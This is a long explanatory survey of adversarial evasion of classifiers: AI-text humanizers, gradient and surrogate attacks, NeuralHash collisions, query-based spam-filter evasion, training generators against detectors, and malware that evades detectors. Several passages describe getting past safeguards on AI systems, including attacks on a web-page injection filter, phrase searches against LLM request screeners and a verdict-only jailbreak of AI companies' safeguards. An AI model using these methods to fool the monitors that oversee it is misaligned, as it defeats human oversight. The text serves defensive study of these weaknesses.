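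Undetectable AI did far worse in a third study. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard on which 11 commercial humanizers rewrite the same 33 texts. Seven commercial detectors estimate the probability that a person wrote each rewrite. The averages ranged from 0.96 for WriteHuman to 0.13 for Undetectable AI. StealthGPT, which had failed against Pangram in 2025, reached 0.60. Many of the rewrites also changed facts in the original texts.

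The studies differ in too many ways to show why Undetectable AI got such different results. Karr and colleagues used scholarly abstracts and the tool's academic settings, while the leaderboard uses essays, business emails, marketing copy and similar texts. The leaderboard figure also averages results from seven detectors, and the makers of humanizers and detectors update their products often. Any finding about whether humanizers beat detectors therefore applies only to the tool, detector and kind of text tested, at the time of the test.

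### Code that anyone can run

Pangram and GPTZero keep their models private, but other developers have released complete detectors. Wang and colleagues ran four of these, and all their experiments together cost about 65 US cents. When they rescored 552 of the texts on a different graphics processor, every score was the same as before. An adversary can also test texts at little cost on a private copy of a detector, knowing that any text that passes will also pass for anyone running the same version with the same threshold.

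Released code may also include the detection threshold, which a written guide like Wikipedia's leaves out. The code for Binoculars, one of the four, includes the score below which the program labels a text AI-written, so an adversary can stop editing once the text scores above that threshold.

An adversary would hardly need that information today. Binoculars flagged none of the unaltered Claude Opus 5 answers in Dhingra and Pruthi's experiment. Binoculars and a similar program, Fast-DetectGPT, judge a text largely by how predictable its words are to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested both on passages from US government agencies and AI rewrites of the same passages, with prompts that pushed the AI towards stereotypical chatbot prose. On the newest passages, which models from 2026 had rewritten, both programs did worse than chance and tended to rate the AI version as more human than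 the original. These results are little evidence of how dangerous it is to publish code, because the programs failed on text that nobody had designed to fool them.

Secrecy also failed to protect Pangram and GPTZero from the humanizer Undetectable AI in Karr and colleagues' study. The humanizer's method is secret too, so outsiders can't tell how its developers evaded the detectors. They may have found general features of human writing or used the detectors' scores as a training signal.

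### Calculating a change from the weights

A spammer can lower a message's score in the simple spam filter from earlier by adding "meeting", which the list shows subtracts 2 points. A modern image classifier has millions of weights, and no single weight has such a plain meaning. But anyone who has all the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if any one part of the input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, whereas an adversary keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

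The standard way to write the adversary's problem is

minimise s(z), subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, z is the changed one and s(z) is the score the test gives it. The distance d(x, z) measures how much the input has changed, and ε is the largest change the adversary will accept. This fixed limit replaces the trade-off in the previous section's games, where the adversary weighed the drawbacks of a change against the gain from passing. A program starts at x, uses the gradient to find the direction that lowers the score fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats from the new point. If the total change exceeds ε, the program scales it back. It stops when the score crosses the threshold.

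Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and making any one of them a shade brighter moves the score by 0.002, up for some pixels and down for others. An adversary with the gradient knows which pixels do which, and can brighten or darken each by one shade so that every change lowers the score. The total drop is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. Without the gradient, the adversary has to choose at random for each pixel. Most of the effects then cancel out, and the score typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.002 = 0.2, and is as likely to rise as to fall. The gradient therefore gives 100 times the effect for the same amount of alteration. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains the weakness of image classifiers by this adding up of many tiny effects that all point the same way.

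The method suits images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas a word has to be replaced whole. A program may no longer run if one instruction is altered. An adversary can still use gradients to choose which replacements to try, but has to check that each one makes sense.

Formulas of this kind also omit the requirement that an attack still work after it has been changed to lower its score. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds this requirement for a filter that protects AI systems from doctored web pages. The attacker looks for the change that best hides the tampering from the filter. The page must look the same to a person, within a limit ε, and the hidden manipulation must still work with at least a given probability. The second condition rules out some changes that meet the first, so the attacker may have to accept a higher score.

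### NeuralHash

A company can lose control of a model's weights without publishing them. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit code. Apple designed NeuralHash so that a picture would keep its code when someone resized or compressed it, unlike an ordinary file checksum, which changes completely if a single pixel does. The system would compare the codes of a user's photos with those of known illegal images, and Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches.

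A check that runs on a phone needs a copy of the model on the phone. Later that month, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reported finding NeuralHash in iPhone software already in use, and explained how to extract it. Within a day, other people had used the extracted model to produce two different pictures with the same code. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues then studied the model systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). With the weights, they could calculate small changes that gave a harmless picture the code of another image, which could bring an innocent user under suspicion. They could also calculate changes to a picture that stopped its code from matching the original's.

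Apple replied that the extracted model was not the final version, and that a second model on its servers would check every match. Apple planned to keep the second model secret, so attackers could not have practised on it. This would have been reasonable protection against harmless pictures altered to look like matches. But the second model would have examined only pictures that had already matched, so it offered no protection against pictures altered so that they no longer matched.

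Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. The extraction of the model was probably not the main reason, because the loudest objections came from privacy advocates, who feared that governments would force Apple to search for other material. Still, the case shows that a tester who installs a model on other people's devices should expect some of those people to read its weights.

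### Surrogate models and transfer

An adversary who cannot get the weights may still be able to use gradients from a surrogate, a different model that does a similar job. The adversary uses these gradients to change an input so that it fools the surrogate, then submits the changed input to the real test. If it fools that test too, researchers say the attack transfers.

An attack developed against one model often works on another because models that learn the same task from similar examples rely on similar features. If two email providers train their spam filters separately, both filters will probably learn to treat "invoice" as a sign of legitimate mail. A spammer who discovers this from one filter can add the word to messages for customers of the other provider. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect for image classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). Many of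 the images altered to fool one network also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on non-overlapping data.

Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) tried this on commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They used three companies' services to train classifiers for handwritten digits, then trained surrogates on the classifiers' answers to their queries. Images they altered using the surrogates fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%.

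Shi and colleagues measured a much lower rate in 2026. Their filter examines screenshots of web pages and blocks those that someone appears to have doctored, for example by hiding text that only a machine can read. The simulated attackers knew that the filter existed and what family of models it belonged to, but did not have its weights. They used three other image models as surrogates. Only 19.6% of the altered screenshots passed the real filter, and 8.4% both passed and went on to mislead the AI system behind it. (The second figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defence and also achieve the attacker's aim.)

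The gap between 19.6% and the earlier rates does not show that models have become harder to fool. Papernot and colleagues built their surrogates from the target's own answers, so the copies were probably closer to the original. The services they attacked had no defence against tampering, and an attack succeeded if the service named any wrong digit. Shi and colleagues' attackers had to get past a filter built to detect altered images. Simpler fakes made without surrogates passed the same filter 9% of the time, but those were whole pages redrawn by an image generator, so the difference between 9% and 19.6% does not measure how much the surrogates helped.

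An attack success rate of 19.6% may still be too high for a tester. If an attacker can submit five versions of a page and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.804⁵, or about 66%. But versions made with the same surrogates will tend to fail together, which lowers the chance. The attacker's success also depends on whether the tester notices the failed attempts.

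Changes that help a text evade one detector can make it easier for another to catch. Wang and colleagues also tested a free humanizer on AI versions of the government passages. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humanizer lowered the score from 0.943 to 0.864 for Jev, a general-purpose model that they simply asked who wrote each text. But it raised Fast-DetectGPT's score from 0.567 to 0.688 and Binoculars's from 0.543 to 0.654. A writer who used Jev as a surrogate would have concluded that the humanizer helped, even though it made the texts easier for the other two detectors to catch.

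An adversary therefore needs a surrogate that resembles the real test, and the best one is often an earlier version of that test. Even if Apple had replaced the NeuralHash model that Ygvar extracted, people could have kept practising on the old one. Shi and colleagues' filter may also be extractable. They assume attackers won't have its weights because users would never see them, but they also describe the filter as running on the user's side, as NeuralHash did. If someone extracted it, attackers would no longer need a surrogate, and the 19.6% figure would no longer describe their chances.

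## What an adversary learns from the test's answers

An attacker without a good surrogate can practise on the real filter, for example by sending test messages to their own mailbox. The number of queries an attacker needs depends mainly on how much each answer reveals.

### The lowest-cost input that passes

Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer knew how many points the filter gave every word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked what a spammer could achieve by experiment alone. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit any other message, and sees only the verdict. The adversary also has an ideal message in mind, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

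c(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|

Here t is the ideal message, xᵢ is the value of feature i in message x (for example, 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not), and cᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. For a spammer, removing the product's name would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The adversary wants the lowest-cost message that passes the filter. Lowd and Meek consider a type of filter vulnerable if the number of queries needed to find that message grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

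Some filters resist this kind of search. If a filter passes only two messages and the adversary knows the less useful one, the adversary can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Linear filters, which add up points for each feature as in the example with "pills" and "winner", are much weaker. When features can take any value, the adversary only has to change the one that moves the score most relative to the usefulness lost. Lowd and Meek prove that polynomially many queries will bring the adversary as close as desired to the smallest possible loss of usefulness.

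Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or does not. Even determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. But if all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's method finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without determining this for every word. It starts from the legitimate message and treats every difference from the ideal advertisement as a change. It undoes each change that isn't needed to pass, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new one could replace. As long as the message has more than twice as many changes as necessary, at least one such improvement remains.

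Lowd and Meek tried this on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up points but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the typical (median) run disguised an advertisement by changing 23 words in about 261,000 queries for naive Bayes, and 10 words in about 119,000 queries for maximum entropy. When the spammer considered only the 1,000 most common words, the typical run changed 34 words in about 25,000 queries for naive Bayes, and 12 words in about 10,000 queries for maximum entropy. No disguise changed more than 1.5 times as many words as necessary. However, 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs failed at the start, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed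 the verdict.

### Innocent words

Spammers would rather have a list of words that gets millions of messages delivered than the best disguise for one message, which they rarely need. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how many words such a list needs to get half of the blocked spam past the same two filters.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
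|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public word counts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words and keeping the first that helped | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing words and keeping the strongest | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses came from comparing how often words appear in ordinary English and in spam. Simpler guesses did badly. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them.

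Even the table's figures of 112 and 149 words make guessing look easier than it is, because a spammer who gets no feedback cannot tell which word list suits the filter. The 112-word result used a list based on Reuters news articles, but spammers would have needed 735 words from that list to beat the maximum entropy filter. The best list against maximum entropy came from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, and was the worst of the four against naive Bayes.

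The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed only nine to get a message through. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to use smaller weights, their attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

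### From one flipped verdict to a ranked list

The small spam filter from earlier blocks any message that scores 5 or more. An advertisement with "pills" and "winner" scores 7. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 5, so the filter still blocks the message, and a spammer who sees only the verdict can't tell that the word helped. The verdict shows a word's effect only if the word moves the score across the threshold, so the spammer first needs a message that scores very close to the threshold.

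Suppose the spammer has a blocked advertisement and a newsletter that passes, and they differ in 1,000 words. Turning the newsletter into the advertisement one word at a time gives a chain of messages that begins with one that passes and ends with one that the filter blocks. The spammer submits the message in the middle. If the filter blocks it, the verdict must flip somewhere in the first half of the chain, and if it passes, somewhere in the second half. Either way, 500 words remain. The next query leaves 250, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about 10 queries are enough to find two neighbouring messages with different verdicts. They differ in a single word. (The score may cross the threshold several times along the chain, but halving always ends at one of the crossings. Lowd and Meek's own version changes one word at a time, which could take nearly 1,000 queries here.)

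The spammer can now test other words by adding each one separately to the barely blocked message. If the message then passes, the word helps. Testing 1,000 words takes 1,000 queries. Suppose 200 of the words help.

To rank those 200 words, the spammer needs words that raise the score. The spammer finds them by adding each of the other 800 words to the barely passing message to see which ones get it blocked, which takes another 800 queries. The spammer then tests each helpful word in the barely blocked message alongside growing sets of 1 to 15 score-raising words. A helpful word that still gets the message through against six of them is stronger than one that fails against three. A binary search finds each word's limit in 4 queries, or 800 for all 200 words. After 10 + 1,000 + 800 + 800 = 2,610 queries, the spammer has sorted the helpful words into up to 16 levels of strength.

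If the filter returned its score, the spammer could send the original advertisement once, then once with each of the 1,000 words added. Each change in the score would be the added word's exact weight, so 1,001 queries would be enough to rank all the words. The spammer would not need to find the threshold or any counterweights. The advantage of seeing scores instead of only verdicts grows with the precision required. With verdicts alone, each query about a word at best halves the uncertainty about its weight, so measuring 1,000 weights to one part in a thousand takes around 10,000 queries.

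The same arithmetic applies to commercial prediction services. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe how Tramèr and colleagues copied models from companies that return a probability with each answer. In a common type of model, logistic regression, that probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w holds the weights, x is the input and β is a constant. The customer knows x and p, and ln(p / (1 − p)) equals w·x + β, so every query gives one linear equation. A model with d weights and one constant has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. When the attackers had to do without the probabilities, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

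### What the theory guarantees

Many filters are not linear. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's result to filters for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if everything on the straight line between any two of its members also belongs to it. For a linear filter, both sets are convex. For an anomaly detector that passes only inputs within a certain distance of normal behaviour, the set of passing inputs is convex.

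Nelson and colleagues make these assumptions:

- features can take any value, and the adversary knows what they are
- the filter always gives the same answer to the same input and does not change during the attack
- the adversary can submit any combination of feature values and sees every verdict
- the adversary knows one input that passes and has a blocked input that would be ideal
- costs add up across features, as in Lowd and Meek's formula

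When the blocked inputs form the convex set, the adversary searches by testing budgets. For a budget C, the adversary uses the whole budget to change one feature at a time, once upwards and once downwards, which takes 2D queries for D features. If the filter blocks all of these inputs, it also blocks every mixture of them, because the blocked set is convex. Nothing within the budget can then pass, so the adversary has to raise it. If one of the inputs passes, the adversary can try a lower budget.

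Suppose a filter has 100 features and the lowest cost of a passing input is between 1 and 1,000. An adversary can find a passing input whose cost is within 10% of that minimum in seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, or 1,400 in total. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster method, and prove that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than the filter has features.

This search leaves most of the filter's boundary unmapped, which is enough for an adversary who needs just one good way through. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) point out in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the paper, that reconstructing a convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

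A polynomial number of queries can still be far too many in practice. If the passing inputs form the convex set, the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, reaching the order of ten billion for 100 features. If the blocked inputs form the convex set and the adversary measures changes to an input by straight-line distance, evasion can take exponentially many queries. The adversary also has to turn a list of feature values into a real email, which Nelson and colleagues call a generally difficult task.

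Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a good rule from a given family of rules, an adversary can efficiently learn a close copy of the rule the defender chose. The defender had to learn from examples of spam and legitimate mail, which perhaps no rule in the family fits perfectly, but the adversary learns from the filter's verdicts, which at least one rule in the family, the filter itself, fits exactly.

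Suppose a spammer knows a filter's threshold and the 20 words it scores, but not how many points it gives each word. If the points are whole numbers from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ possible rules. A rule that disagrees with the filter on more than 1% of ordinary messages has a chance below 0.99⁵⁰⁷⁰ of matching its verdicts on 5,070 of them. Added up over all the possible rules, the chance that any such rule matches is at most about 5%. A spammer who finds a rule that fits all 5,070 verdicts can therefore be 95% confident that it agrees with the filter on at least 99% of ordinary mail.

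Unlike Nelson and colleagues' adversary, this one does not need to design queries. Verdicts on ordinary messages are enough, as long as the adversary knows the family of rules and the filter stays the same. But the guarantee covers only ordinary messages. A disguised advertisement may be unusual enough that the copy and the filter disagree on it, so the spammer still has to check it against the real filter. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with the Enron email collection, the results matched the theory better for support vector machines, a more accurate type of classifier, than for naive Bayes. They call a good learning algorithm a double-edged sword because it helps the person copying the filter as well as the one who built it.

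### Scores, verdicts and silence

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that withholding scores may do little against short attacks, even though scores make a search much faster. Li and Huang's team used two AI models to screen requests to a chatbot. One was Jev, which Wang and colleagues had used to detect AI-written text. It returns a probability for each possible answer to questions that the developer has set in advance. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Li and Huang's team asked to write down its own probabilities. A fixed policy then turned the probabilities into an action, such as passing the request, sending it to a human reviewer or blocking it.

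For each model, Li and colleagues took the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold. An automated search added phrases to each request, kept the phrases that moved the result towards a pass, and used at most eight queries per request.

| Model screening the requests | Passed when the attacker saw probabilities | Passed when the attacker saw only the action |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
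| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

With samples this small, the differences within each row could easily be chance. Against Jev, successful searches took a median of four queries with probabilities and six without, so the probabilities seem to have saved a little time.

Attackers had little opportunity to benefit from scores in the experiment. The requests started near the threshold, where a verdict is most informative, and the search ended after eight queries. In the example with 1,000 words, the score helped mainly because the spammer could start far from the threshold and measure every word. The experiment's actions were also more informative than a plain verdict, because an attacker who sees a request move from "block" to "review" knows that a phrase helped. GPT-6 Astra's figures call for extra caution because it changed its action on 7.5% of identical repeated requests, compared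 with 1% for Jev, so some of the successful searches may have been lucky.

Longer attacks can succeed even when the attacker learns only whether each attempt was blocked. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that this information was enough to get past the safeguards of leading AI companies. Doing so took a very large number of attempts, many of which the safeguards flagged.

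Delaying the answers slows down an attack in which each query depends on the previous answer. If a spammer had to wait a day for each verdict, the 10 halving queries would take 10 days, but the spammer could send all 1,000 word tests on a single day. The spammer could also submit every message in the chain at once and find the flipped verdict in a day, using 999 queries instead of 10. A delay therefore forces the spammer to choose between waiting longer and sending more queries. It helps the provider most if the filter changes while the spammer is waiting.

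A provider that gave no answers would leave the spammer guessing, as in the first row of Lowd and Meek's table. This is hard when a spammer can open a mailbox with the provider and see what arrives, but some people train a filter privately on their own mail. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that a spammer could get answers even from a private filter. He put a remote image in each message so that the sender could detect when the recipient's mail program loaded it. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. Mail programs that refuse to load remote images prevent this. Other testers cannot withhold answers because the test exists to provide them, as with leaderboards that publish a score for every AI model.

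### Detectors as training signals

A spammer who searches for words that help messages get past a filter ends up with a list of those words. With enough feedback from the filter, an adversary can instead train a text generator whose output passes on the first try.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn more of some reward. The reward was the "human-ness" score from a detector of AI-written text. The generator writes some passages, the detector scores them, and the training program changes the generator's weights so that passages like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This repeats many times. Left alone, such a process might end in gibberish that happens to score well, so the researchers limited how far the generator could drift from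 its original behaviour. In a common form of this method, the program maximises

average human-ness score − β × drift

where a larger β keeps the generator closer to the original. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities that two models give to the same text differ.

In a 2023 workshop paper, Nicks and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to evade a RoBERTa-based detector from OpenAI. Less than a day of training lowered the detector's score from 0.84 to 0.62 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance. The trained model was only slightly worse than before at predicting ordinary web text. When the researchers let the model drift further from the original, the score fell to 0.30, which means the detector usually mistook the human text for the AI one. The trained model also became better at evading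 detectors that were not used in its training.

The method needs only the detector's scores, so it works even if the weights are secret. Nicks and colleagues used it with commercial detectors as well as open-source ones. Training takes many queries, but afterward the generator can write any number of texts without querying the detector again. A company that limits how many texts each customer can check therefore makes only the training harder.

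Later researchers have applied the idea to rewriting tools. *AuthorMist* (2025) trains a paraphrasing model with detectors as automated evaluators. *StealthRL* (2026) does the same using only the detectors' confidence scores, and requires each paraphrase to keep the meaning of the original. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (September 2026) reported that training raised a generator's success rate against one detector from 1.5% to 98.5%. The team used this detector, which came from an earlier round of a contest between text generators and detectors, as a surrogate. Because the generator was trained against it, the 98.5% is weak evidence of how the generator would do against other detectors. Part of the generator's success came from writing in simpler language.

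The two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about how much computing power an attacker needs. *StealthRL* found that training a small set of added weights was enough, which takes little computing power. Team DArgk found this much less effective than retraining the entire model. They used different generators and detectors, so both results may hold for the cases they tested.

Other results suggest limits to what a generator can learn from one detector's scores. In *Humanizing the Machine* (2024), a small model tuned against a weak detector did poorly against a strong one. The weak detector was easy to fool, and the model had learned little more than how to exploit that detector's particular faults. An adversary therefore gains most from practising on a good detector, so a company that sells scores from a good detector also gives adversaries the best training signal.

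*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that generators trained to evade detectors keep a recognisable style. The paper's detector, StyleDetect, compares a text's style with samples of AI writing from before such training, and it remained robust against every kind of attack in the study. This is good evidence that text can fool one kind of detector and still carry other signs of AI writing. But if StyleDetect were widely used and returned scores to its customers, adversaries would have a reason to train against those scores too.

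### Limits, bans and the detection of probing

A tester can make probing more expensive by limiting queries. Suppose an email provider lets each account receive 100 suspicious messages a day before it steps in. A spammer who needs the 3,083 queries in Lowd and Meek's table would take 31 days with one account, or one day with 31 accounts. For a spammer who wants to finish in a day, the limit raises the manipulation cost by the price of 30 extra accounts. How much that matters depends on how hard accounts are to get, and the scam artist who studied the African phone lender got 30 SIM cards.

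An adversary can also justify more queries when success would let more messages through. Lowd and Meek estimate that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a spammer who can then get 10 million messages delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries might be too many. By this reasoning, a large provider needs stricter query limits than a small one, because one successful search reaches far more mailboxes.

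Query limits work poorly against attacks that need few queries. Li and colleagues' search used at most eight queries per request and still got some requests through. A provider could hardly ban every customer who rephrases a request a few times.

Query limits also fail if the adversary can practise somewhere else. TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, sells access to anyone at about four US cents per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It also publishes recommended questions for screening requests. An attacker who suspects that a chatbot uses Jev with these questions can buy access and rehearse the attack, and the chatbot's operator would see only the finished version. Li and colleagues' full search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost five cents.

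Account bans are a stronger measure because the adversary loses an account it has already paid for. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguard from accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The results therefore show how well the safeguard holds up without bans, and may overstate the danger from an ordinary customer. They don't show how many accounts a determined attacker would need.

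UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many submissions instead of judging each one separately. Probing often leaves such patterns. In the spam example, the 1,000 tests are copies of one message, each with a single word added, which no ordinary sender would produce. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards UK AISI tested, have developed countermeasures to its attack, but the institute's announcement gives no figures for how well those countermeasures work.

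A provider could automate the search for such patterns by comparing each new message with earlier ones and rejecting near-copies. If the program compares messages rather than accounts, opening new accounts does not help the spammer.

But the spammer also learns something about the rule behind a defence of this kind from every rejection. A patient spammer could first find out how similar two messages can be before the provider reacts, and then make the test messages less similar than that.

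An adversary can also make the queries look less suspicious. Nelson and colleagues mention that an attacker who searches outwards from the ideal message reveals the purpose of the search. A spammer can avoid this by testing words on an unrelated message near the threshold. The copying method in Vorobeychik and Li's theorem is even harder to spot, because it needs only the filter's verdicts on ordinary mail.

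A provider might also try giving occasional wrong answers. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can repeat each query and take the most common answer, while the errors would still affect legitimate senders.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They let a simulated spammer add up to 100 words to each message, drawn from a list of 1,000 that the spammer had found with queries. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, depending on how the spammer had chosen the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages, in which the spam contained words from the same list. Both then blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, even when the spammer kept using the list.

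The simulated spammer did not search again for new words, though a real one would. At 100 queries a day per account, a spammer with one account needs a month to build a word list, so weekly retraining would stay ahead. It would not stay ahead of a spammer with 31 accounts, who needs only a day. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

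## Whether the altered input still does its job

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer could add up to 100 words to an advertisement because the extra words left the sales pitch and the link intact. Many other payloads are easier to damage. Altered malware still has to run, and poisoned training data is useless to an attacker if the model learns nothing from it.

An adversary therefore has to meet two conditions at once. If x is the original input and z is the altered one, the conditions are

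s(z) < τ and w(z) ≥ m

Here s(z) is the filter's score, τ is the threshold at which it blocks, w(z) is how well the altered input does its job, and m is the least the adversary will accept. The attack success rate counts only the attempts that meet both conditions:

P(passes and works) = P(passes) × P(works, given that it passes)

Suppose a researcher alters 100 malicious programs and 90 of them get past an antivirus filter, but only 30 of those 90 still run properly. The attack success rate is 30%, but a researcher who never runs the programs will report 90%. An empty file would score 100% on that measure because it always passes the filter. Shi and colleagues' doctored web pages show the same gap, since fewer than half of those that passed the filter also misled the AI system behind it.

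The value of m depends on the adversary, who may settle for a weaker payload. Suppose a spammer's best advertisement gets through 10% of the time, and a toned-down version sells 40% as well but gets through 90% of the time. Per message sent, the toned-down version earns 36% (0.9 × 0.4) of what the best one would earn without a filter, while the best one now earns 10%. The spammer will switch, but the filter still costs the spammer 64% of the sales possible without it.

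### Changing the features and changing the file

An attacker can give any pixel any valid colour and still have a picture, but replacing a program's instruction to write a file with one to read it changes what the program does. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the need to keep programs working may be the main difference between attacking malware detectors and attacking image classifiers.

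Most malware detectors turn a file into a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, and then score the list. An adversary who knows the detector's weights can calculate which features to change, and some early research on evading malware detectors stopped there. But the adversary still needs a working app with those features, and such an app may not exist.

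Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call a change to the list a feature-space attack and a change to the real file a problem-space attack. If φ(x) is the feature list of the original app and δ is the change that the adversary has calculated, the altered app z will have the features

φ(z) = φ(x) + δ + η

The last term, η, stands for side-effect features, which the adversary must add or change to keep the app valid. Suppose a detector blocks every app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Adding a harmless web address would lower the score by 1.2. The adversary copies the code that contains the address from another app, but that code needs a permission that raises the score by 0.5. The altered app scores 0.3, so the detector still blocks it.

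Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. The reverse holds if the attacker can also produce every permitted change of features in a real, working file. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software usually does not. A defender who finds a successful feature-space attack therefore does not know whether anyone could carry it out.

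No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore use a set of tests and count function as preserved if the altered program gives the same results as the original on every test. Any claim that an attack preserved function can be wrong if the tests miss a difference in behavior.

Their own attack inserted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, in places where it would never run. They tried it on Drebin, a well-known academic detector, and on a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They had white-box access to both. Every altered app their software produced got past the detector, but they left out the apps on which the software failed. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. They argued that the attack's design preserved the malicious function,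 and tested only whether the altered apps would install and start on a phone emulator.

The hardened detector forced the attacker to change more features, but the resulting apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the standard one. One piece of inserted code can change many features at once, so counting changed features overstates the effort needed to manipulate an app.

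### Apps that no longer run

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) checked more thoroughly whether altered apps still worked. They ran each altered app and its original on a real phone for four minutes while a program operated the screen. An altered app passed the strictest check if it did not crash and still made the security-relevant calls to Android that the original had made. They tested their own attack, DroidBreaker, and three others: Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023).

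| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box version | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
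| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Pierazzi and colleagues' original software produced only 4 altered apps from 100 attempts against Drebin, and none against the hardened detector. After the first repair, it produced an app every time and every app evaded detection, but none worked. Android checks an app's code when loading it, and it rejected some of the inserted code even though that code would never have run. After the second repair, all the apps ran, and 32 of 50 behaved like the originals (the paper's text gives 38). Side effects were also larger than planned. Against Drebin, the attack changed an average of 20.7 features per app instead of the expected 5.0.

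These results don't refute Pierazzi and colleagues' main point, since a repaired version of their attack produced working malware that evaded the detector. But their 100% figure measures how often the apps evaded detection, and is little evidence of how many could still have harmed anyone.

Scano and colleagues also evaluated their own attack, and they attribute its four failures to the tools they used rather than to the attack itself. Their strictest check could wrongly fail an app that skips one of the monitored calls but still steals data. It could also pass an app with a broken function if that function starts after the four minutes of automated use.

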